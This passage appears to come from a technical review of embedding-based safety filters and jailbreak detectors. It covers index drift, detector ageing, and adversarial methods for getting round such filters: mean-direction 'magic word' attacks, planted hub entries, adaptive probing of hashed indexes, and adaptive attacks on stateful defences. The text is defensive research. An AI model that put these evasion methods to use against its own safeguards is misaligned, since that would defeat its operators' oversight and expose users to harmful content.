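| 6,000 | 0.842 | 0.732 |
| 12,000 | 0.914 | 0.845 |
| 30,000 | 0.966 | 0.938 |
| 60,000 | 0.985 | 0.973 |

New content tends to fall into the few old clusters that fit it best. As those clusters grow, a search with a fixed budget covers fewer of them. Increasing the budget tenfold cut the loss from 11 points to about one.

Compression was affected much less. The next table shows results from comparing every query with every compressed vector, without using the clusters. "Old" means that the compression method learned its settings from the start of the series.

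| Compression | Adverts, current | Adverts, old | Photographs, current | Photographs, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 dimensions | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| 256 dimensions | 0.844 | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.864 |
| Product quantization, 32 bytes | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.380 | 0.377 |
| The same, after a learned rotation | 0.609 | 0.601 | 0.484 | 0.477 |

Baranchuk and colleagues suggest that the lists of typical values are too short to fit any period closely, so the fit gets only slightly worse when the period changes. Codes that store only the difference between a vector and its centroid were more sensitive to the change. Even with 60,000 distances computed per query, a full rebuild raised their recall by 2.7 points, compared with 0.7 points for codes of the whole vector.

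These were ordinary adverts and photographs, and a safety filter probably keeps its entries for longer than three months. But the first example of a new kind of harm always arrives after the operator has computed the centroids, so it is especially likely to fall at the edge of a cluster.

### Repairing the clusters

A full rebuild recomputes the centroids and reassigns every vector, which is slow for billions of entries. The most complete version of DEDRIFT repairs the index in five steps:

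1. Move each centroid to the average of the vectors now in its cluster, without reassigning any vectors.
2. Pool the vectors from the largest clusters (8 for the photographs, 64 for the adverts).
3. Divide the size of the pool by the median cluster size to get the number of new clusters.
4. Dissolve enough of the smallest clusters to keep the total constant, and add their vectors to the pool.
5. Run k-means on the pool and put the new clusters into the index.

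If the eight largest clusters hold 80,000 vectors and the median cluster holds 4,000, the software makes 20 new clusters and dissolves the 12 smallest old ones.

The first step, moving the centroids, gave most of the improvement on its own and took between 1/170 and 1/70 of the time of a rebuild. However, it can also lower recall. The Flickr data originally contained bursts of plain-coloured placeholders for deleted photographs. When the researchers put these back, moving the centroids lowered recall from 0.917 to 0.832 at a budget of 20,000 distance calculations. All five steps together gave 0.937, close to the 0.942 of a full rebuild. An operator who imports thousands of near-identical banned images at once could have the same problem.

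The fourth step may lower recall on rare kinds of harm. If a rare kind has its own cluster, that cluster is probably among the smallest. DEDRIFT would mix its entries with those of the largest clusters, and k-means would then place most centroids where the common entries are. Baranchuk and colleagues report only average recall, so their results don't show whether recall on rare kinds falls.

### Indexes that adapt as they run

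Mohoney, Sarda and colleagues (2025), in *Quake*, describe a partition index that decides for itself which clusters to change. It estimates how much each cluster $j$ adds to the average search time:

$$C_j=A_j\,\lambda(s_j),$$

where $A_j$ is the share of recent searches that read the cluster, $s_j$ is its number of vectors and $\lambda(s_j)$ is the time needed to scan them. Quake splits clusters that are large and often read, and merges those that are small or seldom read, if the change should save time. During each search it also estimates recall from the results so far and keeps reading clusters until the estimate reaches a target.

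This second feature matters because splitting clusters makes a fixed nprobe cover less of the collection. Mohoney and colleagues tested Quake on a collection of Wikipedia page embeddings that grew from 1.6 million to 12 million over 103 monthly updates. Quake's recall stayed near its 90% target. LIRE, which splits any cluster that grows too large, ended up with ten times as many clusters as it started with, and its recall fell. Mohoney and colleagues' version of DEDRIFT kept recall steady, but on one thread its searches took an estimated 14 times as long as Quake's.

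Quake's rule favours popular content. Few inputs resemble a rare kind of harm, so searches seldom read its cluster, and Quake may merge that cluster into others. The recall estimate could make up for this by having searches read more clusters, but the update test by Loh and Lee showed that the estimate doesn't guarantee recall for a single query.

Graph indexes have more trouble with deletions. The software usually hides a deleted entry from the results immediately, and later removes it and relinks its neighbours. *GrAND* (2026), which describes a graph index for graphics processors, reports that recall falls as hidden entries accumulate.

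Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index*, replaced the contents of a 20,000-vector DiskANN index about ten times. Without repairs, recall fell as low as 0.93, and a single repair recovered about half of the avoidable loss. In a separate test, they deleted the queries' nearest neighbours. Recall among the remaining entries fell from 0.951 to 0.897, and a repair raised it to 0.971. An operator who removes a batch of mistaken entries should repair the graph soon afterwards, because the deletions can cause searches to miss correct entries nearby.

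Mandarapu and Kunkunuru first reported that repairing the index when recall on some test queries dropped worked better than repairing it on a fixed schedule. They withdrew this claim because they had estimated the schedule's results instead of running it. In the corrected comparison, neither approach was clearly better, and recall on the test queries didn't predict later drops.

Shortcuts in the software can also make insertions go wrong. *Slipstream* (Zhao, 2026) speeds up insertions by reusing the neighbours found for the previous item, but returns to the standard method when the new item is too different. The first example of a new kind of harm would usually need the standard method.

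### How quickly does a detector age?

Repairing an index cannot add examples that the reference set lacks. Most evidence on how new kinds of harmful input affect detection comes from trained classifiers. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts that cause a language model to break its safety rules) and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023.

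About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on reusable jailbreak templates. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random, half the time favouring those with the most votes and half the time those gaining votes fastest. They took most of the rest from online forums and checked them by hand. They paired nearly every template with its own harmful request, and took the harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations.

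Researchers fine-tuned a small language model on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. In another run, they retrained the detector on its own labels for each week's prompts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, average recall was 99.7%, compared with 95.8% without retraining. Retraining on human labels gave the same recall.

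Self-labelling works only while each week's jailbreaks look enough like the previous week's for the detector to label them correctly. It also needs enough human labels to start with. With one week of human labels instead of a month, self-labelling reached a recall of 97.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while continued human labelling reached 99.8%. When the researchers froze the language model and retrained only a final layer, self-labelling lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 96.4% to 95.6%.

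The drift may be slow partly because the dataset repeats templates. Its 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts came from only 76 templates, so each template appeared about 40 times on average. A detector that has learned a template can easily recognise it when it contains a new request. The detector did far worse on two kinds of automated attack missing from the data, catching 9% of AutoDAN attacks and 12% of GCG attacks.

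Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that doesn't rely on the wording of an attack. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the request inside it with ten known harmful ones and counts how many kinds of harm the model then produces. It caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG ones. Operators of similarity filters could use a similar monitor to find new examples to store.

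### Adding entries or retraining

A similarity filter could add every input it flags to its reference set. At τ = 0.9, it flags anything within about 26 degrees of an entry. Suppose a variant appears 20 degrees from a stored image. The filter flags and stores it, and can then catch a second variant that is 20 degrees from the first but may be 40 degrees from the original image.

Errors would spread in the same way, from one harmless poster to others like it, so a person should check new entries before the filter uses them. Adding entries this way also wouldn't help with a new kind of harm that starts out too different from every existing entry for the filter to flag.

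When a new kind of harmful content appears, someone has to supply examples of it. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a moderation system at Meta that finds the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe examples and passes them to a language model, which makes the decision. They estimate that updating the stored examples takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks.

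On a set of image-generation prompts unlike its training data, the system had an average precision of 0.229 across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Adding 1,691 examples raised this to 0.791 without retraining. Some of these examples came from another part of the same set, so the result applies when the operator already has good examples of the new content. In tests that included deliberately garbled prompts, an eighth of the examples gave about 60% of the gain. A few entries that fill a gap can evidently improve results a lot, whereas in the codebook study, adding thousands of prompt injections helped little on the most varied benchmark.

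Retraining seems to generalise better from the same examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave several defences one or more examples of each of six jailbreak techniques, and had a language model write 1,000 similar prompts per technique. With one example of each, a fine-tuned classifier cut successful attacks by 99.6% on the same techniques and by 93.6% on unseen variants. A simple classifier trained on embeddings lost more of its effectiveness on the variants, but it doesn't look up stored examples as a similarity filter does, so the comparison is indirect. An operator could still store the generated prompts as filter entries, after checking how many harmless inputs they match.

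### Replacing the encoder

A better encoder might place rare inputs more accurately, but the operator can't simply switch to it, because different encoders use different coordinates and can give the same item entirely different vectors. Suppose a new encoder only swaps the old one's first and third coordinates. A copy of the first section's firearms advert, stored as (0.8, 0.6, 0), gets the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8). Its similarity is 0.36 to its own stored entry and 0.8 to the violent group's poster, (0, 0, 1). Both are below τ = 0.9, so the filter misses an exact copy.

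An operator who switches to a new encoder has to run every stored example through it, then rebuild the index and relearn any compression. For a few thousand prompts this takes minutes at most. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) estimates two to four days on one graphics processor for 100 million items and three to six weeks for a billion. These figures are rough, and the paper's estimate for a million items is about 100 times as high per item. Re-encoding also requires the original items, so an operator who deleted them for legal or privacy reasons and kept only the embeddings can't switch this way.

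Vejendla's temporary solution is a small network that converts new embeddings into approximations of the old ones. After training on 20,000 items embedded by both encoders, the best version kept 98% to 99% of the search recall of a full replacement. The remaining failures often involved rare names, so the method is probably least reliable on rare inputs. It is safer to keep the old encoder running until the new reference set is ready, but this isn't possible if an outside provider withdraws the encoder first.

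When content and reference sets change, the thresholds have to change too. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) scored 1,379 sentence pairs with each of six encoders. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another, although both encoders ranked the pairs in roughly the same order as people did.

Tacheny addresses this by converting each encoder's scores to a common scale based on human ratings. For a filter, resetting τ on harmless traffic to give the desired false-positive rate is more direct. Any other distance-based setting, such as a re-ranking margin, also needs to be recalibrated.

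A classifier trained on embeddings also depends on its encoder, and its failure can be harder to detect. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the embeddings given to a toxicity classifier. Its ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones fell to chance, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. They describe the noise as a shift of about one degree, but their formula adds it to each of 896 coordinates, which makes the shift about 31 degrees. Random noise also only roughly imitates a change of encoder, but the result still shows that confidence is a poor warning sign of failure.

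A new encoder will catch a somewhat different set of inputs than the old one, even at the same false-positive rate. In Tacheny's test, two encoders disagreed about which of two sentence pairs was more similar in 8% to 15% of comparisons. Before switching, the operator should run new variants of each rare kind of harmful input through both versions of the filter. Exact copies of reference examples won't reveal a difference, because they score 1 with any encoder.

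## How can an adversary exploit the embedding space?

The misses described so far are accidental, but an adversary can deliberately search for harmful inputs that the filter misses. Recall measured on ordinary traffic may therefore overstate how well the filter resists attack. Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from search engines, image classifiers and safeguards that feed embeddings to a trained classifier, and much less comes from filters that compare inputs with stored examples.

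### The direction that texts share

If text embeddings spread evenly over the sphere, their average would be close to zero. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 encoders and found that the average, $\mu$, was usually far from zero. Ren, Sun and Liang repeated this with ten languages for one multilingual encoder, and the average barely changed direction.

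For embeddings of length 1, the average similarity between two randomly chosen texts is $\|\mu\|^2$. The table gives this value for five of the encoders, along with the change in their average benchmark scores after two corrections.

| Encoder | Length of μ | Average similarity of random texts | Change after removing the shared direction | Change after full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.72 | +0.62 points | −5.18 points |
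| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | 0.58 | +0.69 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 | +0.23 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.59 | 0.35 | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.64 |

The first encoder is closely related to multilingual-e5-large. When the codebook study used multilingual-e5-large, nearly all the harmless prompts on one benchmark scored at least 0.80.

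A shared direction is a weakness because every similarity score depends on it. Let $m_a$ and $m_b$ be the components of two embeddings along that direction, and $\varphi$ the angle between what is left of them. Then

$$\cos(a,b)=m_a m_b+\sqrt{1-m_a^2}\,\sqrt{1-m_b^2}\,\cos\varphi.$$

Suppose a stored harmful text and a new variant both have a component of 0.8, and their remainders have a similarity of 0.8. The score is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.8, or 0.93, so a filter with τ = 0.9 flags the variant. If the variant's component falls to 0.6 and its remainder keeps the same direction, the score drops to 0.86 and the filter misses it. The same shift changes the variant's similarity to every entry in the reference set, and its average score against unrelated entries falls from 0.64 to 0.48.

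*Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (2025) reports that this method degraded embedding-based safeguards and that the weakness carried over from one encoder to others.

The same paper proposes a defence that needs no retraining. The operator estimates μ from a large sample of text, subtracts it from every embedding and rescales the result to length 1. The researchers tested this on one encoder, sentence-t5-base, with three types of classifier trained on its embeddings. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. The correction removed most or all of the loss in AUC that the attack had caused and also raised AUC on ordinary text. Standardisation, which rescales each coordinate separately, gave little protection.

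Ren and colleagues prefer a variant that deletes only the component along the shared direction. If $u$ is μ scaled to length 1 and $m$ is the component of an embedding $e$ along $u$, the corrected embedding is

$$e'=\frac{p}{\|p\|},\qquad\text{where } p=e-m\,u.$$

This variant is less sensitive to errors in the estimate of μ. In the worked example, it gives a score of 0.80 both before and after the shift, because the score depends only on the remainders. Subtracting μ, which has a length of 0.8, gives 0.80 before the shift and 0.78 after. Both methods give lower scores than the original 0.93, so the operator has to reset τ.

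Removing the shared direction clearly improved classification for 29 of the 38 encoders and clearly harmed none. However, Ren and colleagues had added some encoders because they had a large μ, so a typical encoder may gain less. Full whitening, a stronger correction that makes the embeddings vary equally in all directions, lowered scores for all five encoders in the table.

These benchmarks measure usefulness, not resistance to attack. The security test used classifiers and the same attack the researchers had already designed against uncorrected embeddings. An adversary who knew about the correction could look for another weakness. The ten languages did not include Tamil or Malay, so an operator who screens those languages should check that their embeddings share the same average.

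### Hubs and anti-hubs

Some stored entries are neighbours of very many inputs, and others are neighbours of almost none. Researchers call them hubs and anti-hubs. The usual measure counts how often entry $x$ appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other entries:

$$O_k(x)=\#\{y\ne x:\ x\in N_k(y)\},$$

where $N_k(y)$ is the set of $y$'s $k$ nearest neighbours. The average of $O_k$ is always $k$, so every hub leaves fewer places for the rest.

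*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that in many dimensions, points tend to be almost equally far from one another. A point slightly closer to the average than the others can therefore be the nearest neighbour of many of them without being close to any.

Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, found that a collection of newsgroup posts contained 268 that were empty or held only spaces. Ten of these were each among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 100 other posts, and 252 were not among the ten nearest neighbours of any other post.

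Newer encoders have hubs too. In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) measured 17 combinations of encoder and dataset, mostly images, with $k=5$. Between 9% and 31% of items were anti-hubs, meaning they appeared on no neighbour list, and the 1% of items that appeared most often did so 4 to 17 times as often as average. Scaling embeddings to length 1, as cosine similarity does, reduced the average share of anti-hubs only from 20% to 12%.

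#### False alarms and misses

A hub in the reference set is likely to cause false alarms, but only if its scores reach τ. An operator can find such hubs by running the filter on harmless traffic and counting the flags each entry causes.

An anti-hub does no harm under the basic rule with exact search, because any input that scores at or above τ against it is still flagged. It is a problem for filters that limit the number of neighbours they consider. If a filter votes among five entries or re-ranks a shortlist of 100, entries for common kinds of harm can push out the only relevant one. In a graph index, an anti-hub is also likely to have few links leading to it.

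Entries for rare kinds of harm may well be anti-hubs. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026), which models document retrieval for language models, argues that common topics crowd out documents on minority topics. In its model, a document's chance of being the nearest neighbour falls exponentially as the density of other documents around it rises.

Several corrections rescale distances to give isolated entries more neighbours. The one that worked best in Salvy and colleagues' comparison starts from the average distance $\ell_i$ between entry $i$ and its own nearest neighbours. Leaving out the adjustment for the input itself, one round changes the input's distance $d_i$ to

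$$d_i'=d_i\sqrt{\bar\ell/\ell_i},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average of $\ell_i$ over all entries. Repeated rounds reduced the average share of anti-hubs from 20% to almost zero.

In a filter with a fixed threshold, this is equivalent to giving isolated entries wider caps, which can also take in harmless inputs. Of the three entries from the first section, the two firearms adverts are 0.28 apart, while the violent group's poster is 1.41 from both. With one neighbour per entry, the correction multiplies distances to the poster by 0.683 and distances to the adverts by 1.528. At τ = 0.9, the filter flags anything within 0.447 of an entry. The correction reduces the distance to the group's other poster from 0.535 to 0.365, so the filter now catches it, but it also reduces the distance to the harmless concert poster from 0.471 to 0.322, so the filter flags that as well.

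#### Planted hubs

An adversary who can add entries to a collection can try to create a hub. This is a risk for a filter that stores user reports or flagged uploads without checking them. A planted entry could cause many false alarms or take up places on a shortlist.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for vector databases. It runs a varied sample of queries and looks for hubs, which are items that come up unusually often. It also checks whether the queries that return an item come from many unrelated clusters, and whether the item still comes up after small changes to the queries. The scanner found 90% of planted hubs when it could flag only 0.2% of all items, and all of them when it could flag 0.4%. Hubs aimed at a single topic could evade a scan of the whole collection, but separate scans of each topic found all of them.

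*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) found that methods for reducing hubness involved a trade-off between security and search quality, and that removing suspicious entries worked better. Deleting every entry that came up more than twice as often as the median reduced a measure of planted entries' dominance in the top ten results from 53–77% to 2–7%, while recall stayed at about 95%.

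A filter shouldn't automatically delete hubs, the entries that match often. An entry may match often because it is a good example of a very common kind of harm. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) also finds that hubs help a search move quickly through a graph index.

### Queries chosen after seeing the answers

Many indexes depend on random choices made during construction. The usual guarantee is that, for any query fixed in advance, the search succeeds with high probability over those choices. The guarantee does not cover an adversary who sees each answer before choosing the next query, because the answers can reveal something about the random choices.

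In *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024) proved that this gap matters. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) uses random functions to sort entries into buckets, so that similar entries probably share at least one bucket. Their theorem covers strings of bits, where distance is the number of bits that differ. If an entry lies within distance $r$ of a query, the search should return some entry within distance $cr$, where $c$ is greater than 1. For any fixed query, the search fails with probability at most $\delta$.

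Now suppose one entry is isolated, with every other entry at least $2cr$ away. Under mild conditions on the settings, someone who adapts to the answers can find a query within $r$ of that entry for which the search returns nothing. The number of queries needed is at most of the order of

$$\log(cr)\cdot\log(1/\delta).$$

Random guessing would take about $1/\delta$ queries, so cutting $\delta$ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million makes it 1,000 times as slow. But the same cut only doubles the theorem's bound, so making the index more reliable is a poor defence.

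The theorem is a concern for detecting rare kinds of harm, because their entries are the most likely to be isolated. It applies most directly to binary fingerprints and one-bit codes, and it doesn't cover HNSW or k-means clusters. It also assumes an adversary who knows the stored entries and can choose the exact bits of each query, whereas a filter's users can usually only submit an image or text and see whether the filter blocks it.

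PQR-Search has a similar limit, since Loh and Lee assume that queries don't depend on the secret seed used to generate its rotation. Exact search makes no random choices, so attacks that exploit such choices can't defeat it.

#### Indexes that stay correct

Researchers have since designed randomised indexes that remain reliable when an adversary adapts. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *On Differential Privacy for Adaptively Solving Search Problems via Sketching*, keep many independent copies of an index and combine answers from a few of them, adding noise so that the output reveals little about any one copy. The method needs about $\sqrt T\cdot s$ copies for $T$ queries, where $s$ is the largest number of entries within distance $cr$ of any query. It suits sparse collections, because crowded ones make $s$ large.

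*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) offers several alternatives. The paper assumes an adversary who has unlimited computing power, chooses the stored data and may know the algorithm's code, but doesn't know its random choices.

- Fair sampling returns a random entry from all those within $r$, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the index.
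- The bucket method divides the entries into groups. Noisy answers from many copies of an index show which groups contain a match, and the software then searches those groups exhaustively.
- The ring method divides the space between $r$ and $cr$ into rings and privately picks one in which fair sampling will be fast.
- A "for-all" index uses so many hash functions that, with high probability, no failing query exists.

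The next table applies their formulas to one million 256-bit codes and one million queries, with $c=2$. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows only rough proportions.

| Method | Comparisons per query | Memory relative to ordinary LSH |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSH (not robust) | 100 | 1 |
| Fair sampling | 100 + D | 1 |
| Buckets | 4,000 | 160 |
| Rings | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| For-all | 100 | 256 |
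| Exact search | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

$D$ is roughly the number of entries within $2r$ of the query for each entry within $r$. It is less than 1 for an isolated entry, so the robust method that needs the fewest resources protects the entries that are at risk under the 2024 theorem. $D$ can be large when a query has many entries just outside the matching distance.

Memory for the bucket and ring methods grows with the square root of the number of queries. To cover one day, a platform that checks a billion images a day would need about 32 times the memory shown. The for-all index's memory doesn't grow with the number of queries, but it does grow with the length of the codes, so long embeddings need a lot of memory.

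These proofs are about growth rates, and nobody has yet shown that the methods are practical in a safety filter. The methods may also become faster. For the related problem of finding the entry furthest from a query, *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (2026) presents a robust method whose query time grows with the collection at the same rate as that of the classic non-robust method.

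Like exact search, a robust index can't catch an altered image that scores below τ against every entry.

### Which defences survive an informed adversary?

A defence that stops a known attack may fail once the adversary knows how the defence works. The table shows how far researchers have tested defences against such adversaries.

| Defence | Tested against someone who knows it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
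| Mean correction | No | Largely stopped the original attack |
| Scans for planted hubs | Partly | Caught single-topic hubs when the scan covered each topic separately |
| Secret random choices | Yes, by proof | Ordinary LSH fails, but robust constructions hold |
| Limits on repeated probing | Yes | Four defences for image classifiers failed |
| Several encoders | Not in the studies cited here | Unknown |
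| A second type of detector | Not in the studies cited here | Unknown |

Secrecy alone gives limited protection, since the adversary in the 2024 theorem succeeds without knowing the hash functions. Researchers disagree about how much secrecy helps protect image fingerprints. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) found existing fingerprints vulnerable and judged that secret settings were unlikely to help. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found three widely used fingerprints, including PDQ, fairly robust and attributed this partly to random variation in how they are computed.

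Randomised smoothing uses randomness more systematically by combining results from many randomly altered copies of an input. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies it to neural image fingerprints without retraining them. Smoothing can provably protect the fingerprints against sufficiently small pixel changes, but the proof doesn't cover structured edits such as crops, and the paper leaves stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

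#### Limiting repeated probing

People who search for a filter's weak points often submit many similar inputs. A stateful defence is also a similarity filter, but its reference set is the recent queries it has stored. It compares each new query with them and blocks the query or the account if the similarity is too high.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that one stateful defence had reduced the success of leading attacks on image classifiers to as little as 0%. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) then showed that adversaries who adapted to four such defences succeeded almost every time.

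The problem is harder for text than for images. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) explains that an adversary can reword a request freely, so the defence has to judge similarity by meaning. Ordinary chatbot users also send many similar requests, which makes false alarms more likely.

Limits on probing can still make an attack harder. One defence against copying a model forced the adversary to create as many as 65 accounts. An operator can also reveal less with each refusal. An adversary learns far more if WSO2's guard returns the matched phrase and score than if it simply refuses. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tested one early defence only where the adversary saw no scores, and that defence depended on keeping the model secret.

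#### Adding another encoder or detector

If two encoders each miss 10% of an adversary's inputs, both miss only 1% when the misses are independent, but could both miss the full 10% if they share a weakness. The attack on the shared direction carried over between encoders, so independence is a poor assumption. Before adding a second encoder, an operator should measure how many altered inputs get past both.

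A second detector of a different type is more likely to fail on different inputs. A list of exact names, for example, doesn't depend on the embedding space. Classifiers have their own weaknesses that an adversary can exploit, and one trained on the filter's embeddings can't recover information the encoder has lost.

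## How do these filters compare with classifier-based monitors?

A similarity filter measures how close an input is to stored harmful examples. A classifier-based monitor also learns from harmless examples, so it can use whatever features distinguish them from harmful ones. When test inputs come from familiar sources, classifiers usually match or beat a similarity filter on the same embeddings, though the advantage is sometimes very small. On unfamiliar sources and new kinds of harm, classifiers can miss most harmful inputs too.

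Most of the tests in this section measured working prompt filters, so they are more direct evidence than the findings on search and compression. But they compare types of attack and don't separate common kinds of harm from rare ones.

### Four kinds of monitor

The alternative that needs the least compute is a small classifier trained on the same embeddings as a similarity filter. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt filter of this type. Its encoder takes 35 milliseconds per prompt, and its fastest classifier takes about 2.

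A probe is also a small classifier, but it reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. An operator who already runs the model can collect these with almost no extra computation, but one who buys access to a closed model has to run a second, open model to get activations.

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known example. Ahmed and colleagues report a latency of 255 milliseconds for its second version.

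Asking a large general-purpose model whether a prompt is harmful usually takes more compute than the other options, because the model has to process every input and write an answer. However, this method needs no training, and the operator can change the policy by rewriting the instructions.

### A boundary instead of caps

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on the three stored items from the first section and a collection of harmless concert posters. For an embedding scaled to length 1, with coordinates $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, the classifier learns the score

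$$3u_1-u_2+u_3$$

and flags anything that scores at least 0.9. The weights are invented, but they show what a boundary can do that a cap can't.

| Input | Highest similarity to a stored item | Classifier score | Flagged by the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, new firearms advert | 0.98 | 2.33 | Yes |
| B, the violent group's other poster | 0.86 | 1.29 | Yes |
| C, harmless concert poster | 0.89 | 0.78 | No |

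The classifier learned from the harmless examples that concert posters have low values on the first coordinate, so it can flag B and spare C. No similarity threshold could do both.

The drawback is that the boundary cuts the whole sphere in two rather than enclosing the harmful examples, so it classifies even kinds of input that nobody has labelled. A harmful item with the embedding (0, 1, 0) would score −1, which makes it look even more harmless than the concert poster. A similarity filter with τ = 0.9 would also miss this item, since its best similarity is 0.8, but it would catch later copies once the operator stored one.

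Training can also produce a classifier that misses rare kinds of harm. Logistic regression minimises the average error over all its training examples, and a single poster among 10,000 adverts hardly affects that average. The fitted boundary may leave the poster on the harmless side, and the classifier then misses even an exact copy of the poster it was trained on. A similarity filter with exact search gives that copy a score of 1.

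The lookup methods in the next two tests store harmless examples as well as harmful ones, so they are closer to a classifier than the basic rule is.

### The same embeddings with different rules

Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, collected 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks, and set aside a fifth for validation. They tried four encoders, including NVIDIA's NV-Embed, with several decision rules.

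| Decision rule | Encoder | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the nearest stored prompt | NV-Embed | 88.0% | 3.1% |
| Average label of the ten nearest | NV-Embed | 87.4% | 4.1% |
| Neural network | NV-Embed | 86.9% | 2.4% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | Snowflake | 78.1% | 0.9% |

On the same embeddings, the lookup caught about one percentage point more jailbreaks than the neural network and raised slightly more false alarms. The validation set held about 320 jailbreaks, so that difference is three or four prompts, and neither method was clearly better. The random forest used another encoder and a stricter operating point, so its results don't isolate the effect of the decision rule.

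Ahmed and colleagues found a larger gap. They embedded 30,568 prompts with a small encoder, bge-small, and compared seven classifiers, including one that labels each prompt by a vote among its five nearest training examples. The false-positive rates in the next table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
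| Gradient boosting (decision trees built in sequence) | 95.9% | 5.0% | 0.990 | 70 ms |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 6.7% | 0.984 | 53 ms |
| Five nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 3.4% | 0.969 | 89 ms |

All three methods flag a prompt whose harm score is at least 0.25. If the five neighbours' votes count equally, as they do by default in the software, at least two neighbours must be harmful for the vote to flag a prompt. This strictness explains part of the difference in recall, and it also gave the vote the fewest false positives. The vote's lower AUC suggests it was somewhat worse at other thresholds too.

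The lookup was also the slowest of the three, which is surprising for so few examples. Exact search over 26,000 short embeddings should take about a millisecond with efficient software. The choice between a lookup and a small classifier should therefore hardly affect latency, since the encoder takes most of the time either way. The paper's headline figures of 95.9% recall and 37.6 milliseconds come from two different classifiers, and the time excludes some overheads.

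#### How much of this is the data?

Most of the harmful prompts in *Reflex-Guard* came from Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke a model, and all the harmless ones came from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. A classifier could do well on this data by recognising which collection a prompt came from. The paper describes a separate test set that was 56% harmful, with harmful prompts from other sources, but the published accuracy, precision and recall fit a test set that was 51% harmful, the same share as in the full dataset. The test prompts therefore probably came from the same sources as the training prompts.

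Ayub and Majumdar got much weaker results from similar methods in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*. They trained classifiers on 467,057 prompts, 23.5% of them malicious. Their best combination, a random forest with OpenAI's embeddings, had an AUC of 0.764, while logistic regression had only 0.637. Nearly all the prompts, both malicious and harmless, came from one collection, so the classifiers could gain little from recognising a prompt's source. Their task may also have been harder in other ways.

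The paper's reported recall of 87% isn't comparable with the figures above because the paper seems to calculate precision and recall with harmless prompts as the positive class. One of its baselines has an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, yet its precision is 76%, which is about the share of harmless prompts in the data.

### The export-control study

A Japanese study seems to show the opposite result, with a simple average beating a trained classifier. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi wanted to keep unrelated questions away from a chatbot that answers questions about export controls. Their filter averages the embeddings of 86 allowed questions written by experts, rather than harmful ones, and refuses any query whose cosine similarity to that average is too low. The trained classifier was a support vector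 machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. It learned from the same 86 questions and 86 unrelated or dangerous ones.

Rzepka and colleagues tested both by adding one to five random export-control terms to queries the chatbot should refuse. The table shows the share refused in the larger test set of 336 queries.

| Encoder | Average, 1 term | Classifier, 1 term | Average, 5 terms | Classifier, 5 terms |
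|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98.5% | 98.2% | 100% | 51.5% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71.4% | 96.4% | 58.3% | 64.3% |
| bge-m3 | 71.4% | 97.0% | 28.6% | 70.2% |
| sentence-bert-base | 78.0% | 89.3% | 19.6% | 56.6% |
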